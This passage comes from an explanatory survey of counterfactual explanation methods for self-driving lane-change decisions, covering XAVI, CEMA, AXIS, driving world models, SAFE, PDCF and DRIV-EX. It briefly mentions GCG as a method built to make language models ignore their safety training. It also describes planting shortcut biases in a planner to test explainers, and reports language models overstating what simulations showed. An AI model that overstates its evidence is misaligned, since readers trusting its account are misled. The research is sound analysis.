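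The other vehicles follow fixed paths during a simulated drive, so none of them reacts to the ego vehicle. If a driver would slow down to let the ego vehicle in, IGP2 can account for this in its plan only if it has already forecast it.

### Reading the drives that the planner had already tried

XAVI (eXplainable Autonomous Vehicle Intelligence), a method that Gyevnar and colleagues introduced in the same paper, reuses the drives that IGP2 simulated while making its decision, instead of running new simulations. It organises them into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, which covers the goals and paths sampled for other cars, the manoeuvres tried, the rewards and how each drive ended. The probability of a manoeuvre at a given point is the number of times the search chose it there, divided by the number of times the search reached that point.

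Suppose a passenger asks why the car changed lanes instead of going straight on. XAVI first works out how the simulated drives in which the ego vehicle went straight on tended to end. It then compares the average rewards:

ΔR = E[R | the chosen manoeuvres] − E[R | going straight on]

The reward component with the largest difference becomes the effect that the explanation mentions. To find the cause, XAVI takes each forecast for each of the other cars and measures how far the ego vehicle's choice of manoeuvres would shift if that forecast were certain:

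D = Σ p(ω) · log₂(p(ω) / p(ω | g, s))

Here ω is a sequence of manoeuvres, p(ω) is its probability across all the simulated drives, and p(ω | g, s) is its probability in the drives where the other car had goal g and path s. If D is the same for all of a car's forecasts, XAVI ignores that car. Otherwise it names the forecast with the smallest D.

In an invented example, IGP2 gives vehicle 1 an 80 per cent chance of turning right and a 20 per cent chance of going straight on. The search chooses a lane change in 80 per cent of the drives where vehicle 1 turns right and in 30 per cent of those where it goes straight on, which makes 70 per cent overall. D is then about 0.04 for turning right and 0.49 for going straight on, so XAVI names the right turn. The measure tends to favour forecasts that IGP2 rated as likely, because they have the most weight in the overall figure. This suits a passenger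 who wants to know what the car predicted.

Gyevnar and colleagues ran XAVI on the cut-in scene ten times, with random changes to the cars' starting positions and speeds. XAVI's explanation was that going straight on would probably have taken longer "because vehicle 1 probably changes right then exits right". In some runs the cars started so close together that going straight on would probably have caused a collision, and XAVI gave the same cause for the collision. The researchers point out that vehicle 1's slowing explains the delay, while its cutting in explains the collision. XAVI can't express this difference because it describes other cars only by their whole manoeuvres.

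XAVI is arguably more faithful than most methods because it summarises the drives that determined the decision. Its designers still won't call it totally faithful without a formal proof, partly because the network leaves out how the scores were updated. XAVI also has no record of manoeuvres that the search never tried, and it always gives a car with only one forecast a D of zero, however much that car influenced the plan. The researchers suggest removing each car in turn and planning again as a more robust test, but they expected this to need a lot of computing.

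### A hundred alternative worlds

CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems) runs new simulations instead of relying on the planner's records. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, designed it to work with any model that can simulate traffic forward with probabilities. In their tests, IGP2 is both that model and the planner whose decisions CEMA explains. In the cut-in scene, a passenger sees on a screen that the car is about to move left and asks why. CEMA then goes through these steps:

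1. It rolls the scene back to just before the lane change. To study the influence of other cars, it goes back further, to the start of whatever the ego vehicle was doing before that. The limits are two and five seconds.
2. It simulates 100 alternative worlds from that point, drawing the other cars' goals and paths from IGP2's forecasts.
3. It marks each world 1 if the lane change occurs and 0 if it doesn't.
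4. It averages each part of the reward over the worlds marked 1 and subtracts the average over the worlds marked 0. The largest difference gives the purpose of the manoeuvre.
5. It describes the other cars in each world with yes-or-no features, such as "decelerates", "slower than the ego vehicle" or "turns right". It does this separately for the time before the lane change begins and the time after.
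6. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the mark from these features, and ranks the features by their weights.

A logistic regression has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability of a lane change, each x is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is not, and each w is that feature's weight. As an invented example, suppose vehicle 1 turns right in 70 of the 100 worlds and the ego vehicle changes lanes in 63 of those. In the other 30, vehicle 1 goes straight on and the ego vehicle changes lanes in 6. The odds of a lane change are 9 to 1 in the first group and 1 to 4 in the second. If "turns right" is the only feature, its weight is ln(9 ÷ 0.25), or about 3.6. If vehicle 1 had turned right in all 100 worlds, there would have been nothing to compare, and the method couldn't have identified the turn as a cause.

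For the actual scene, CEMA identified saving time as the main purpose of the lane change. The features with the most weight were vehicle 1 slowing down and, before the lane change, cutting in from the left. A program turned these results into answers by filling in sentence patterns. The answer to why the car would change lanes was "It will decrease the time to goal." The answer to why that would save time was "Because vehicle 1 will be slower than us", and the answer to why vehicle 1 would be slower was "It will decelerate and turn right." The researchers entered the questions in coded form, so the tests don't cover understanding what a passenger means.

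The passenger can also ask what would have happened if vehicle 1 hadn't cut in. CEMA looks for a simulated world in which vehicle 1 stayed in its lane and reports what the ego vehicle did there: "We would've gone straight."

### A surrogate under another name

The last step of Gyevnar and colleagues' method fits a logistic regression to counterfactual worlds. This regression is a surrogate model because it imitates the planner's choice of whether to change lanes, and the method closely resembles LIME. Gyevnar and colleagues nevertheless write that they "avoid using a surrogate model", unlike earlier work that explained driving decisions with decision trees.

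LIME and CEMA generate their altered cases differently. LIME can switch features on and off independently, which produces scenes that could never occur. In CEMA's simulations, a car that turns right also slows down first, as a real one would. But this means that "decelerates", "slower than the ego vehicle" and "turns right" mostly appear together, so the regression has little basis for separating their effects. Their ranking may then depend on details of the fitting procedure.

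Still, CEMA's simulations are better evidence than correlations in recorded traffic. IGP2 draws each car's goal independently, much as a medical trial assigns treatments at random. If the ego vehicle changes lanes more often when vehicle 1 turns right than when it goes straight on, other drivers' behaviour is unlikely to explain the difference. But the random draw can't separate the effect of vehicle 1 slowing down from the effect of it turning. To do that, a researcher would have to force vehicle 1 to slow down and then go straight on, or to turn without slowing much.

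The relative-speed feature could also receive a large weight partly because it is a result of the lane change. For the period after the lane change begins, CEMA averages the difference in speed between vehicle 1 and the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle moves left, it keeps its speed, so vehicle 1 counts as slower. If it stays behind vehicle 1, it has to brake, and the two speeds become more alike. Measuring relative speed only before the manoeuvre, or comparing vehicle 1's speed with the ego vehicle's target speed, would avoid this problem.

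CEMA can only name causes that are on its list of features. The published list covers acceleration, relative speed, stopping and types of manoeuvre, but not distances. In the motorway example, CEMA could not have reported that the car on the left was 40 m back, although the planner would have stayed in its lane had that car been 34 m back. Users can easily fix this, because the method accepts any features they define.

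CEMA takes its rule for ranking causes from psychology. Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas proposed that people choose a cause by imagining worlds close to the real one and picking the factor that most consistently accompanies the outcome. If they are right, CEMA should pick causes that people find natural. This supports the plausibility of its explanations, but their faithfulness needs separate evidence.

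### Tests with more cars and worse forecasts

CEMA's designers tested it on the four scenarios that Albrecht and colleagues had used for IGP2. The cut-in scene is the only one in which the ego vehicle changes lanes on an open road. The others are a right turn at a junction, an entry to a roundabout and a merge into a queue of traffic. CEMA's designers counted an explanation as correct if it agreed with the one IGP2's designers had given for the same scenario. For the cut-in scene, IGP2's designers had explained that the ego vehicle changes lanes to avoid being slowed down.

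A planner's designers are well placed to explain what it does, and IGP2 is unusually easy to inspect. But Albrecht is also an author of the CEMA paper, and the account describes what the planner ought to do in such a scene. An independent check would be to remove the supposed cause and see whether the decision changes.

In a harder version of the cut-in scene, the researchers added two lanes and raised the number of vehicles to 20, which gave the regression 180 features. CEMA still ranked the same causes at the top. The researchers made sure that the ego vehicle performed the same manoeuvres as before, so the extra cars had no effect on it. The test therefore shows that CEMA can ignore irrelevant cars, but not that it can separate the effects of several relevant ones. The ranking also calls for caution because, with 180 features and 100 worlds, many different sets of weights could fit the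 data equally well, and the set chosen depends on how the fitting procedure penalises large weights.

To see how many simulated worlds CEMA needs, the researchers repeated the analysis with samples of 5 to 100 worlds, drawing 50 samples of each size. CEMA identified the right causes even from small samples, and the weights of the main causes increased with sample size.

The last test concerns forecasts. IGP2 sometimes gives a possible path almost no probability, in which case 100 worlds might not include it at all. CEMA therefore adjusts the probabilities with a formula known as additive smoothing:

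φᵢ = (θᵢ + α) / (1 + dα)

Here θᵢ is IGP2's probability for path i, d is the number of possible paths, and α (alpha) sets the strength of the adjustment. CEMA normally uses an α of 0.1. If vehicle 1 has three possible paths, a path to which IGP2 assigns a probability of 1 per cent appears in about 8 per cent of the worlds. Part of the evidence for an explanation therefore comes from futures that are very unlikely under IGP2's own probabilities.

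Gyevnar and colleagues raised α in steps to 31.6, where three paths become almost equally likely whatever IGP2 had forecast. The weights of the causes hardly changed. They take this as a sign that CEMA works even with poor forecasts, which is a fair reading if the aim is to find out which behaviour by other cars goes with a lane change. The same result is a weakness for an engineer who wants to know what the ego vehicle forecast for vehicle 1, because an explanation that barely changes when near-uniform guesses replace the forecasts carries little information about them. The engineer would do better to read IGP2's probabilities directly or to use XAVI, which includes them in its sentences as "probably" and "likely".

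### Letting a language model question the simulator

AXIS (Agentic eXplanations via Interrogative Simulation) carries out the kind of test that XAVI's designers had thought too expensive. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, connect a large language model to a simple driving simulator. The model receives a written description of the scene and the passenger's question, and can send the simulator four kinds of query:

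| Query | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| Add | Puts in another vehicle with a given starting point and goal |
| Remove | Runs the scene from the start without a given vehicle |
| What if | Makes a vehicle carry out a given manoeuvre at a given time, then runs the scene on |
| What | Reports what a vehicle was doing at a given time |

After each query, the language model reads a description of the outcome and writes a provisional explanation. It can stop whenever it has enough information, up to a limit of ten rounds, and then writes a final version. It took about five rounds on average.

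With "remove" and "what if", AXIS intervenes directly in the simulation. It can make vehicle 1 stay in its lane, whereas CEMA looks for a simulated world in which the vehicle happens to stay there. AXIS also doesn't need a planner with readable forecasts, because it only has to override a vehicle's actions and let the simulation continue. It could therefore in principle explain a learned policy, though its tests used planning algorithms from the work on IGP2.

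The researchers used ten scenarios, each with up to five vehicles, and 22 questions in total. Five scenarios show ordinary driving, two include a driver who behaves irrationally, and three have a vehicle hidden from view. The researchers compared each language model's explanations with those it wrote from the scene description alone, without the simulator. Another language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, scored each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 against a description the researchers wrote. They also gave Claude the explanation and asked it to pick the ego vehicle's goal and next manoeuvre from four options each.

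The first two score columns and the two count columns in the table below come from the published averages. The "all rounds" column averages the paper's scores for each scenario over every round, weighted by the number of questions in each scenario.

| Model | Correctness, no simulator | AXIS, best round | AXIS, all rounds | Goals right (of 22), without → with AXIS | Next manoeuvres right (of 22), without → with AXIS |
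|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 3.22 | 13 → 16 | 13 → 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 3.30 | 11 → 16 | 13 → 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 3.17 | 10 → 14 | 6 → 14 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 3.85 | 12 → 15 | 13 → 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 3.66 | 11 → 11 | 13 → 11 |

(The paper's text lists OpenAI's o1 among the five models, but its results are for o4-mini.)

Gyevnár and colleagues report that AXIS improved correctness for every model, by 7.67 to 17.83 per cent. Their own averages give a range of roughly 7 to 21 per cent. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, the gain is about the size of the standard error. More importantly, the researchers scored AXIS on its best round, which they chose partly by its correctness score. The explanations written without the simulator had no such advantage. Averaged over all rounds, the gain almost disappears for Llama and becomes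 a small loss for DeepSeek-R1. That average puts AXIS at a disadvantage, because it includes early attempts made after a single query. A fairer figure would be the score of the final explanation, which is the one a passenger would receive.

The abstract also reports a 23 per cent improvement in goal prediction for four models. This is a relative figure, equivalent to three to five more right answers out of 22. The results for predicting the next manoeuvre are mixed, with large gains for Llama and losses for three of the others. Without an explanation, the judge picked the right goal 56 per cent of the time and the right manoeuvre 53 per cent of the time. With explanations from DeepSeek-R1 and AXIS, it was right 50 per cent of the time on both.

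The evidence for AXIS is better on the cut-in scene. All five models scored higher with the simulator, even when their scores were averaged over all rounds. GPT-4.1 rose from 2.33 to 3.78, while DeepSeek-R1 barely changed, from 4.33 to 4.36. These results cover only one scene and three questions. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might use the queries better.

Using a language model as the judge adds uncertainty. The researchers found that it often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, although they had instructed the models not to include raw data. The description it used as a standard for the first scenario also contains an error. The ego vehicle moves right to prepare for an exit, but the description has it moving left, so an accurate explanation would contradict the standard.

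Some of the explanations go beyond what the simulations showed. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the ego vehicle in the cut-in scene changed lanes "exclusively" to avoid vehicle 1. It cited two tests in which the ego vehicle had no reason to change lanes when vehicle 1 was removed or prevented from cutting in. Those tests show that the lane change depended on vehicle 1, but they don't rule out other necessary conditions, such as a clear left lane or a goal straight ahead. DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the ego vehicle moved to avoid a "conflict" with vehicle 1, but the result it cited was that staying in the lane would have meant slowing down a lot. A passenger would think that avoiding a conflict was about safety and that avoiding a slowdown was about saving time.

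The order of the queries could also distort the explanation. In the seventh round, Llama tended to remove a vehicle it hadn't tested before and then base its explanation on that result alone. Its scores dropped in that round and mostly recovered in the next. AXIS does not force the final text to agree with the simulator's answers, even if every answer is correct.

One of the scenarios with a hidden vehicle shows a limit of counterfactual explanations that better wording wouldn't remove. The ego vehicle is following vehicle 1, which moves right for no visible reason. The ego vehicle then moves right too because, according to the researchers, it infers that something is blocking the lane. A "what if" query that keeps vehicle 1 in its lane could show that the ego vehicle was responding to vehicle 1. But a planner that only copied the car in front would respond the same way, without inferring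 anything. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to look at the planner's internal estimate of what lies ahead.

### Re-running a recorded drive

XAVI, CEMA and AXIS all depend on scenes that began in a simulator. After a real lane change, an investigator has camera recordings but cannot re-run the scene. Driving world models might make this possible. These networks generate video of what a car's camera would see next, given the recent past and a planned path. Some of their developers advertise them as able to show what would have happened if the car had acted differently.

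Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, argue that the usual way of running these models answers a different question. The model receives the video up to some moment, H, and an alternative action, a′. It doesn't receive the rest of the recording, F⁺, which shows what the other drivers went on to do. The two questions are

p(Y | H, a′) and p(Yₐ′ | H, F⁺)

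where Y is the video that follows. The first asks what might happen after H if the car does a′. The second asks what would have happened on this particular drive, and it needs Pearl's abduction step, with the whole recording as evidence. If another car cut in half a second after H ended, a model that sees only H has no way of knowing that.

To measure the difference, the researchers built 186 short cases in the CARLA driving simulator, 45 of which involve a car cutting in. They ran each case three times. The first run is the "recording", and in the second the ego vehicle speeds up, slows down or stops while everything else happens as before. In the third, the ego vehicle does the same as in the second, but the other car never makes its move. They then scored each generated video v by

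(Δ(v) − Δ(no event)) / (Δ(true) − Δ(no event))

where Δ is how much more a video resembles the second run than the third. A score of 0 means that the event is missing, and a score of 1 means that it is fully there.

In the cut-in cases, the usual method scored 0.45 with the world model Vista and 0.39 with another, DrivingWorld. Both scores mean that the generated videos were closer to a scene in which nobody cut in. In one example, Vista removed the other car, while DrivingWorld left it in its old lane. The videos looked fluent, so viewers would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

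The researchers then gave the models the rest of the recording. Their method estimates the distance to everything in each recorded frame, works out how it would look from the car's new position, and uses the world model to fill in whatever the camera didn't capture. The scores for cut-ins rose to 0.73 and 0.67. Across all the cases, nearly the whole improvement appeared before the world model filled anything in, so it came from the recording rather than from what the model had learned about traffic. When the researchers used frames from half a second too early, most of the improvement disappeared.

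CEMA has a similar gap. It draws its simulated worlds from IGP2's forecasts at the restart point and does not use what the other drivers did afterwards. "We would've gone straight" therefore describes a typical drive from that point, and it may be wrong for the actual drive if another car braked a moment later.

Even with the recording added, these re-runs cover only one second, and the other cars follow a script, so they don't react to the ego vehicle. Zhang and colleagues point out that human drivers need about a second to react anyway, though they accept that questions of liability would require traffic that responds. But a lane change takes several seconds, so the driver behind has time to slow down or close the gap.

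Another limitation is that the re-runs change what the ego vehicle does and show what its camera would have seen. An investigator who wants to know why a car moved left needs to know what the ego vehicle would have decided if vehicle 1 had acted differently. She could feed the driving software a video like the one from the third run of each case, in which the other car never cuts in. But CARLA produced those videos by running the scene again with a different script, which can't be done on a real road.

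## Experiments that search for the smallest change that reverses the decision

An investigator who can't recreate a drive can still edit the driving software's input and see whether the decision changes. The invented planner takes four numbers as input, so she could find its thresholds by hand. A learned model may take a camera image or a page of text, and nearly every possible edit to these produces gibberish. Since 2023, researchers have tried several ways to search for a small edit that makes sense to a person and reverses the decision.

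### Repainting the picture

Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, explained a network that looks at a photograph from a car and outputs either "move forward" or "stop/slow down". Lane changes are not among its options, but later highway work grew out of the method. SAFE first computes a saliency map, which marks the parts of the photograph that had the most influence on the output. A second network, the generator, receives the photograph, the map and the opposite decision, and paints an altered photograph. A third network learns to tell altered photographs from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic results. The training also includes a penalty:

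Σ |x − x′| · (1 − s)

The sum runs over the pixels. For each pixel, x is the old value, x′ is the new value and s is the saliency, from 0 to 1. Changing a pixel with a saliency of 1 adds no penalty, so the generator learns to make its changes where the network was most sensitive.

With this penalty, 93.8 per cent of the altered photographs produced the opposite decision. Two image generators that did not use the map reached 56.4 and 55.1 per cent. In one photograph, SAFE faded out the car ahead, and the network switched from "stop" to "go". In another, it faded out a pedestrian and a yellow vehicle and turned a street sign into a green traffic light. Samadi and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to rely on relevant things. But a generator also learns what "go" photographs usually look like, so it may have painted the green light because such photographs often contain one. A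 researcher would have to undo the three changes one at a time to find out which were needed to reverse the decision.

STEEX and OCTET, two earlier methods for driving images, edit features that the user selects, such as the traffic lights. Samadi and colleagues quote success rates of 97.3 per cent for STEEX and 96.1 per cent for OCTET. Both are slightly higher than SAFE's, but SAFE scored better on two measures of how realistic the images look.

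*SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to reinforcement-learning policies, including some that drive on a simulated highway. These policies take four consecutive images as input, so the generator has to produce four altered images that are consistent with each other. The researchers report that it reversed decisions more reliably, and with smaller changes, than two earlier image generators. In their opening example, the policy had chosen to speed up, and they asked for a scene in which it would slow down without changing lanes. The generator surrounded the ego vehicle with other cars. One or two cars might have been enough, so it is hard to tell from the picture which car matters.

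SVCE, another method from this period, uses Shapley values to guide its search. A search that changed only the highest-scoring inputs could miss a decisive one, such as the rear gap that scored 0 in the invented planner.

### Searching a simpler copy of the policy

Instead of editing the image directly, a researcher can edit a list of the vehicles in the scene. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2023) does this for highway-driving policies that take four overhead images as input and choose between left, right, faster, slower and idle. Its method, PDCF, trains a small "student" network to imitate the policy from 24 numbers giving the vehicles' positions and speeds. PDCF runs Wachter and colleagues' search on the student, redraws the edited list as images and feeds them to the original policy.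 An edit counts as valid only if the original policy switches to the same new action as the student.

| Highway policy | Valid edits: PDCF | Valid edits: two image generators | Pixels changed: PDCF | Pixels changed: two image generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 97.4% | 88.4%, 78.1% | 1.5% | 89%, 59% |
| DQN | 87.4% | 99.8%, 73.9% | 1.8% | 99%, 80% |
| PPO | 97.4% | 80.6%, 75.2% | 1.9% | 89%, 73% |

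A2C, DQN and PPO are three standard training algorithms. One image generator beat PDCF on the DQN policy, but it changed 99 per cent of the pixels, which is closer to drawing a different road than to finding a small change. The validity figures also depend heavily on λ, the weight on reaching the new decision. Lowering λ from 0.99 to 0.1 reduced PDCF's validity for the PPO policy from 97.4 to 22.3 per cent.

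The edits are easy to read. PDCF changed the A2C policy's decision from "faster" to "left" by moving the car ahead closer to the ego vehicle. It changed "faster" to "slower" by putting one car behind the ego vehicle and another in front. Samadi and colleagues take such edits as a sign that the policy is rational, but this is a judgement of plausibility, and it isn't obvious why a car behind should be a reason to slow down.

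The final check on the original policy usefully discards edits that change only the student's decision, but it doesn't establish that an edit is the smallest one for the original policy. Suppose the student moves left once the car ahead is within 20 m, while the original policy already does so at 25 m. PDCF would report 20 m, and the edit would pass because the original policy also moves left there, although 25 m would have been enough. The researchers measured how well the student imitates the policy mainly by its reward, which on the highway was 92 to 102 per cent of the original's. Two policies can earn the same reward while changing lanes at different moments, so this figure doesn't measure fidelity. Testing the original policy at a few points between the actual scene and the edited one would show how far the two thresholds differ.

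### A planner that reads a description of the road

LC-LLM is a language model that makes lane decisions from text. Its input describes a highD scene in a fixed template. The template lists the ego vehicle's lane, speed, acceleration, size and positions over the last two seconds, then the type, speed and distance of each surrounding vehicle. The model outputs a few notes, a digit for its intention (0 to keep the lane, 1 for left, 2 for right) and a path with one point for each of the next four seconds.

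In *DRIV-EX*, Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) treat LC-LLM as the planner of an ego vehicle and search for small edits to the description that change the digit. They trained three versions of LC-LLM, based on the open language models Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The difficulty is that text can't change gradually. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers, and there is no token halfway between "car" and "truck". But the model represents each token by an embedding, a long list of numbers, and those numbers can change gradually. DRIV-EX uses both forms:

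1. It starts with the embeddings of the original description.
2. It replaces each embedding with the nearest real token, gives the resulting text to the planner and computes −log P(y\*), where P(y\*) is the probability of the digit the researchers want. The less likely the digit, the larger the result.
3. It works out which small shifts in the embeddings would make the digit more likely, and applies them.
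4. A second copy of the language model, without the training for planning, writes the description again, one token at a time. At each position it picks the token v with the highest total ℓ(v) + B(v) + B′(v). Here ℓ(v) is the model's own score for v as the next piece of text, B(v) is higher the closer v is to the shifted embedding, and B′(v) is higher the closer v is to the original token.
5. The planner reads the new description, and DRIV-EX records the decision and goes back to step 2.

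After 15 rounds, DRIV-EX returns the description closest to the original among those that produced the wanted digit. The rewriting step is included because steps 2 and 3 alone would often produce text that no longer describes a scene.

The search can change only certain slots in the template: the ego vehicle's type, size, speed and acceleration, and the type, position, speed and distance of the other vehicles. Cardiel and colleagues count a result as a success if the decision changes, every slot holds a value of the right kind within the range found in the training data, and the text scores at least 0.95 on a standard measure of similarity to the original. Two random scenes with the same number of vehicles score 0.864 on average, and changing a single item gives 0.989, so the threshold allows a few changes.

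Because the number of tokens is fixed, DRIV-EX can't add or remove a vehicle. It could never produce "had there been no car on the left", which is probably the first explanation a passenger would think of.

### Two digits that cause a collision

In one published scene, the ego vehicle is a 17-metre truck travelling in the right-hand lane at 91.37 km/h. Another truck is 27 m ahead at 87.44 km/h, and a car is alongside on the left at 98.21 km/h. The planner detects that the way is blocked ahead and on the left, and keeps the truck in its lane.

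DRIV-EX changes two digits, so the ego vehicle now travels at 97.37 km/h and the car alongside at 93.21 km/h. The planner moves left to overtake, although its notes still list the left side as blocked. Its path takes the ego vehicle 3.2 m sideways in four seconds and leads to a collision after three.

Cardiel and colleagues present this as a minimal change that exposes a dangerous decision. It does expose one, but it is less clear which of the two changed digits caused it. The first makes the ego vehicle close in on the truck ahead at about 10 km/h instead of 4, which is an ordinary reason to overtake. The second makes the car alongside fall back instead of pulling away. The first digit might have been enough, because Cardiel and colleagues found elsewhere that the Llama3 version tends to move left once the ego vehicle's own speed passes a threshold. If so, it would be wrong to say that the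 ego vehicle moved left "because the car beside it was slower".

As an optional last step, DRIV-EX can restore the original values in every combination to see which changes are still needed to reverse the decision. An average result changes 2.8 groups of tokens, so this takes only about seven extra tests. This step also raised the success rate for Llama3 from 61.3 to 65.3 per cent.

### How often the search succeeds

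Cardiel and colleagues began with 809 scenes, out of 24,000, in which the recorded driver's path would lead to a collision within four seconds if vehicles held their speeds. They kept the scenes in which the planner made a safer choice than the driver, which left 75 for Llama3, 49 for Mistral and 90 for Qwen2.5. They then searched for a way to get the planner to make the same choice as the driver.

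The table compares DRIV-EX with three existing methods. PEZ shifts the embeddings but has no rewriting step. DAB rewrites the text, as DRIV-EX does, but explores more freely. GCG, which was designed to make language models ignore their safety training, tries many token swaps and keeps the best. "Adapted" versions have extra rules that keep the text close to the original. Each cell lists the figures for Llama3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, in that order.

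| Method | No reversal found (%) | Success (%) | Success that leads to a collision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAB | 0 / 8.2 / 1.1 | 33.3 / 24.5 / 7.8 | 14.7 / 20.4 / 7.8 |
| DAB, adapted | 53.3 / 59.2 / 73.3 | 41.3 / 38.8 / 24.4 | 30.7 / 34.7 / 21.1 |
| PEZ | 2.7 / 0 / 3.3 | 45.3 / 42.9 / 23.3 | 37.3 / 40.8 / 17.8 |
| PEZ, adapted | 2.7 / 0 / 5.6 | 49.3 / 57.1 / 30.0 | 37.3 / 40.8 / 23.3 |
| GCG | 1.3 / 2.0 / 11.1 | 58.7 / 20.4 / 13.3 | 44.0 / 18.4 / 8.9 |
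| DRIV-EX | 36.0 / 16.3 / 41.1 | 61.3 / 69.4 / 34.4 | 56.0 / 61.2 / 22.2 |

DRIV-EX has the highest success rate for all three language models. For Llama3, its lead over GCG is two scenes out of 75, though GCG used about five times as much computation. For Qwen2.5, the adapted PEZ found one more collision than DRIV-EX. The researchers tuned every method on the 75 Llama3 scenes, which include all but four of the Mistral scenes, so the rates could be lower on new scenes.

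DRIV-EX found no reversal in more than a third of the Llama3 scenes. This doesn't show that those decisions are robust, because GCG could edit the same slots and reversed all but one of the 75 decisions, although it often broke the template. DRIV-EX may fail because no acceptable edit exists or because 15 rounds aren't enough to find one.

The search tries to change a single digit, so the planner might have changed that digit without changing its path. Cardiel and colleagues checked for this by measuring how far each path moves sideways. In the recorded data, a sideways shift of about 0.9 m separates lane changes from lane keeping. By that standard, the path matched the new digit in every counterfactual for Llama3, in 91.8 per cent for Mistral and in 90 per cent for Qwen2.5.

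The collision test used for these results ignores the fact that real drivers brake and make room, so a "collision" would not necessarily have been a crash. Even the recorded drivers' own paths fail the test in 3.4 per cent of scenes, far more often than real motorway drives end in a crash.

The tests also mostly address the opposite of the question a passenger would ask after a lane change. Only one of the 214 test scenes starts with a lane change and has "keep lane" as the target decision. Nothing in the method prevents that search, but the success rates provide almost no evidence of how well it would work.

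### Shortcuts that the researchers planted

It is usually impossible to mark an explanation of a learned planner as right or wrong, because nobody knows the true cause of the decision. Cardiel and colleagues got around this by creating the cause themselves. They trained two versions of the Llama3 planner on altered data:

- In the "vehicle" version, the ego vehicle's type went with particular lane decisions. Every ego vehicle that moved right was a truck.
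- In the "digit" version, the last digit of the other vehicles' speeds went with the decision. When the ego vehicle moved right, each of those speeds ended in 3, 6 or 9.

Both planners performed about as well as a normal one on data that contained the planted pattern, but they were much less safe when it was missing or reversed. This drop shows that they relied on the pattern rather than learning to drive only from the rest of the description.

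The researchers then ran DRIV-EX on scenes where the planted slot had an ordinary value. With the vehicle shortcut, DRIV-EX changed the vehicle type in 89.5 per cent of 19 cases, and the change matched the planted rule, such as turning a car into a truck, in 84.2 per cent. It changed other tokens 8 per cent of the time. With the digit shortcut, it changed the last digits 52.9 per cent of the time and other tokens 5.3 per cent of the time. The new digit fitted the rule in 34 per cent of cases, or nearly two-thirds of the changes. If each decision had three matching digits, as moving right did, random changes would fit the rule about a third of the time.

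This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than CEMA's agreement with the planner's designers, which depended on what people thought the planner ought to do. Here the training data determined the cause, which was absurd, so an explainer that only produced plausible reasons would have cited gaps and closing speeds and failed the test.

But the test is easier than real use because the testers already know which shortcut to look for. A description for the Llama3 planner has about 33 tokens that DRIV-EX may change, so an 8 per cent rate means two or three unrelated changes in each scene. Someone who didn't know about the planted rule and saw a single result would see the vehicle type as one of a few possible causes. The shortcut stands out only when the changes from many scenes are counted together. A planted shortcut is also easier to find because it sits in one slot and always holds in the training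 data, while a bias that a planner learns by itself may be weaker and spread over several inputs.

### The planner's own sideways speed

Cardiel and colleagues then applied the method to a Llama3 planner trained on the original data, without a planted shortcut. They took 33 successful results in which the decision changed from "keep lane" to a right lane change with a collision, and counted how often each token had changed. The ego vehicle's sideways speed had changed in more than half of them. The original speeds were between 0 and 0.43 km/h to the right, and the new ones were between 0.47 and 4 km/h.

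In one case, changing a single digit reversed the planner's decision. The ego vehicle was in the left lane at 116 km/h, and in the lane to its right were a truck 23 m ahead and a car 11 m behind. DRIV-EX raised the rightward speed from 0.29 to 1.29 km/h, still below walking pace, and the planner moved the vehicle to the right, causing a collision. Cardiel and colleagues describe this as a shortcut that the planner learnt "at the expense of physical safety".

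The shortcut may have come from the training data. highD records human drivers, and some of the descriptions start when the driver is already changing lanes. In one published training example, the car is moving right at 3.49 km/h and has drifted 1.5 m in the past two seconds, and the correct answer is "right lane change". Sideways speed is an excellent predictor of what a human driver is about to do, but it is a bad reason for a planner to change lanes, because the ego vehicle's sideways speed is partly the result of the planner's own earlier decisions. A gust of wind or a small measurement error could start an unwanted lane change.

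The researchers trained two more versions to see whether removing the clue makes the planner safer. One version left out sideways speed and acceleration, and the other left out all speeds and accelerations for the ego vehicle and its neighbours.

| Information removed | Score for lane decisions (F1, 1 is perfect) | Forward path error | Sideways path error | Collisions in the validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
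| None | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 753 (3.1%) |
| Sideways speed and acceleration | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 736 (3.1%) |
| All speeds and accelerations | 0.90 | 1.33 | 0.55 | 631 (2.6%) |

Cardiel and colleagues conclude that removing the biased inputs makes the planner more robust. Removing sideways speed led to 17 fewer collisions in 24,000 scenes, but this is weak evidence because the difference could easily be chance, and training the same planner twice might produce one as large. Removing all speeds had a clearer effect, reducing collisions by 16 per cent, but it also removed information that a planner needs, and the forward error nearly doubled.

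The small effect has two possible explanations. The shortcut may be real but seldom decisive in ordinary traffic, so a search can exploit it even though it causes few of the planner's usual mistakes. Or the retrained planner may still use the shortcut, since the description still lists the ego vehicle's positions over the past two seconds, and a planner can work out the sideways speed from those. Researchers could test this by editing the positions and checking whether the retrained planner still moves right.

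### Explanation or weak spot

Attackers also search for the smallest change that will fool a model, as GCG's origin shows. Samadi and colleagues separate the two uses by the kind of edit. A counterfactual changes something meaningful, such as the position of a car, while an attack makes changes that look like noise.

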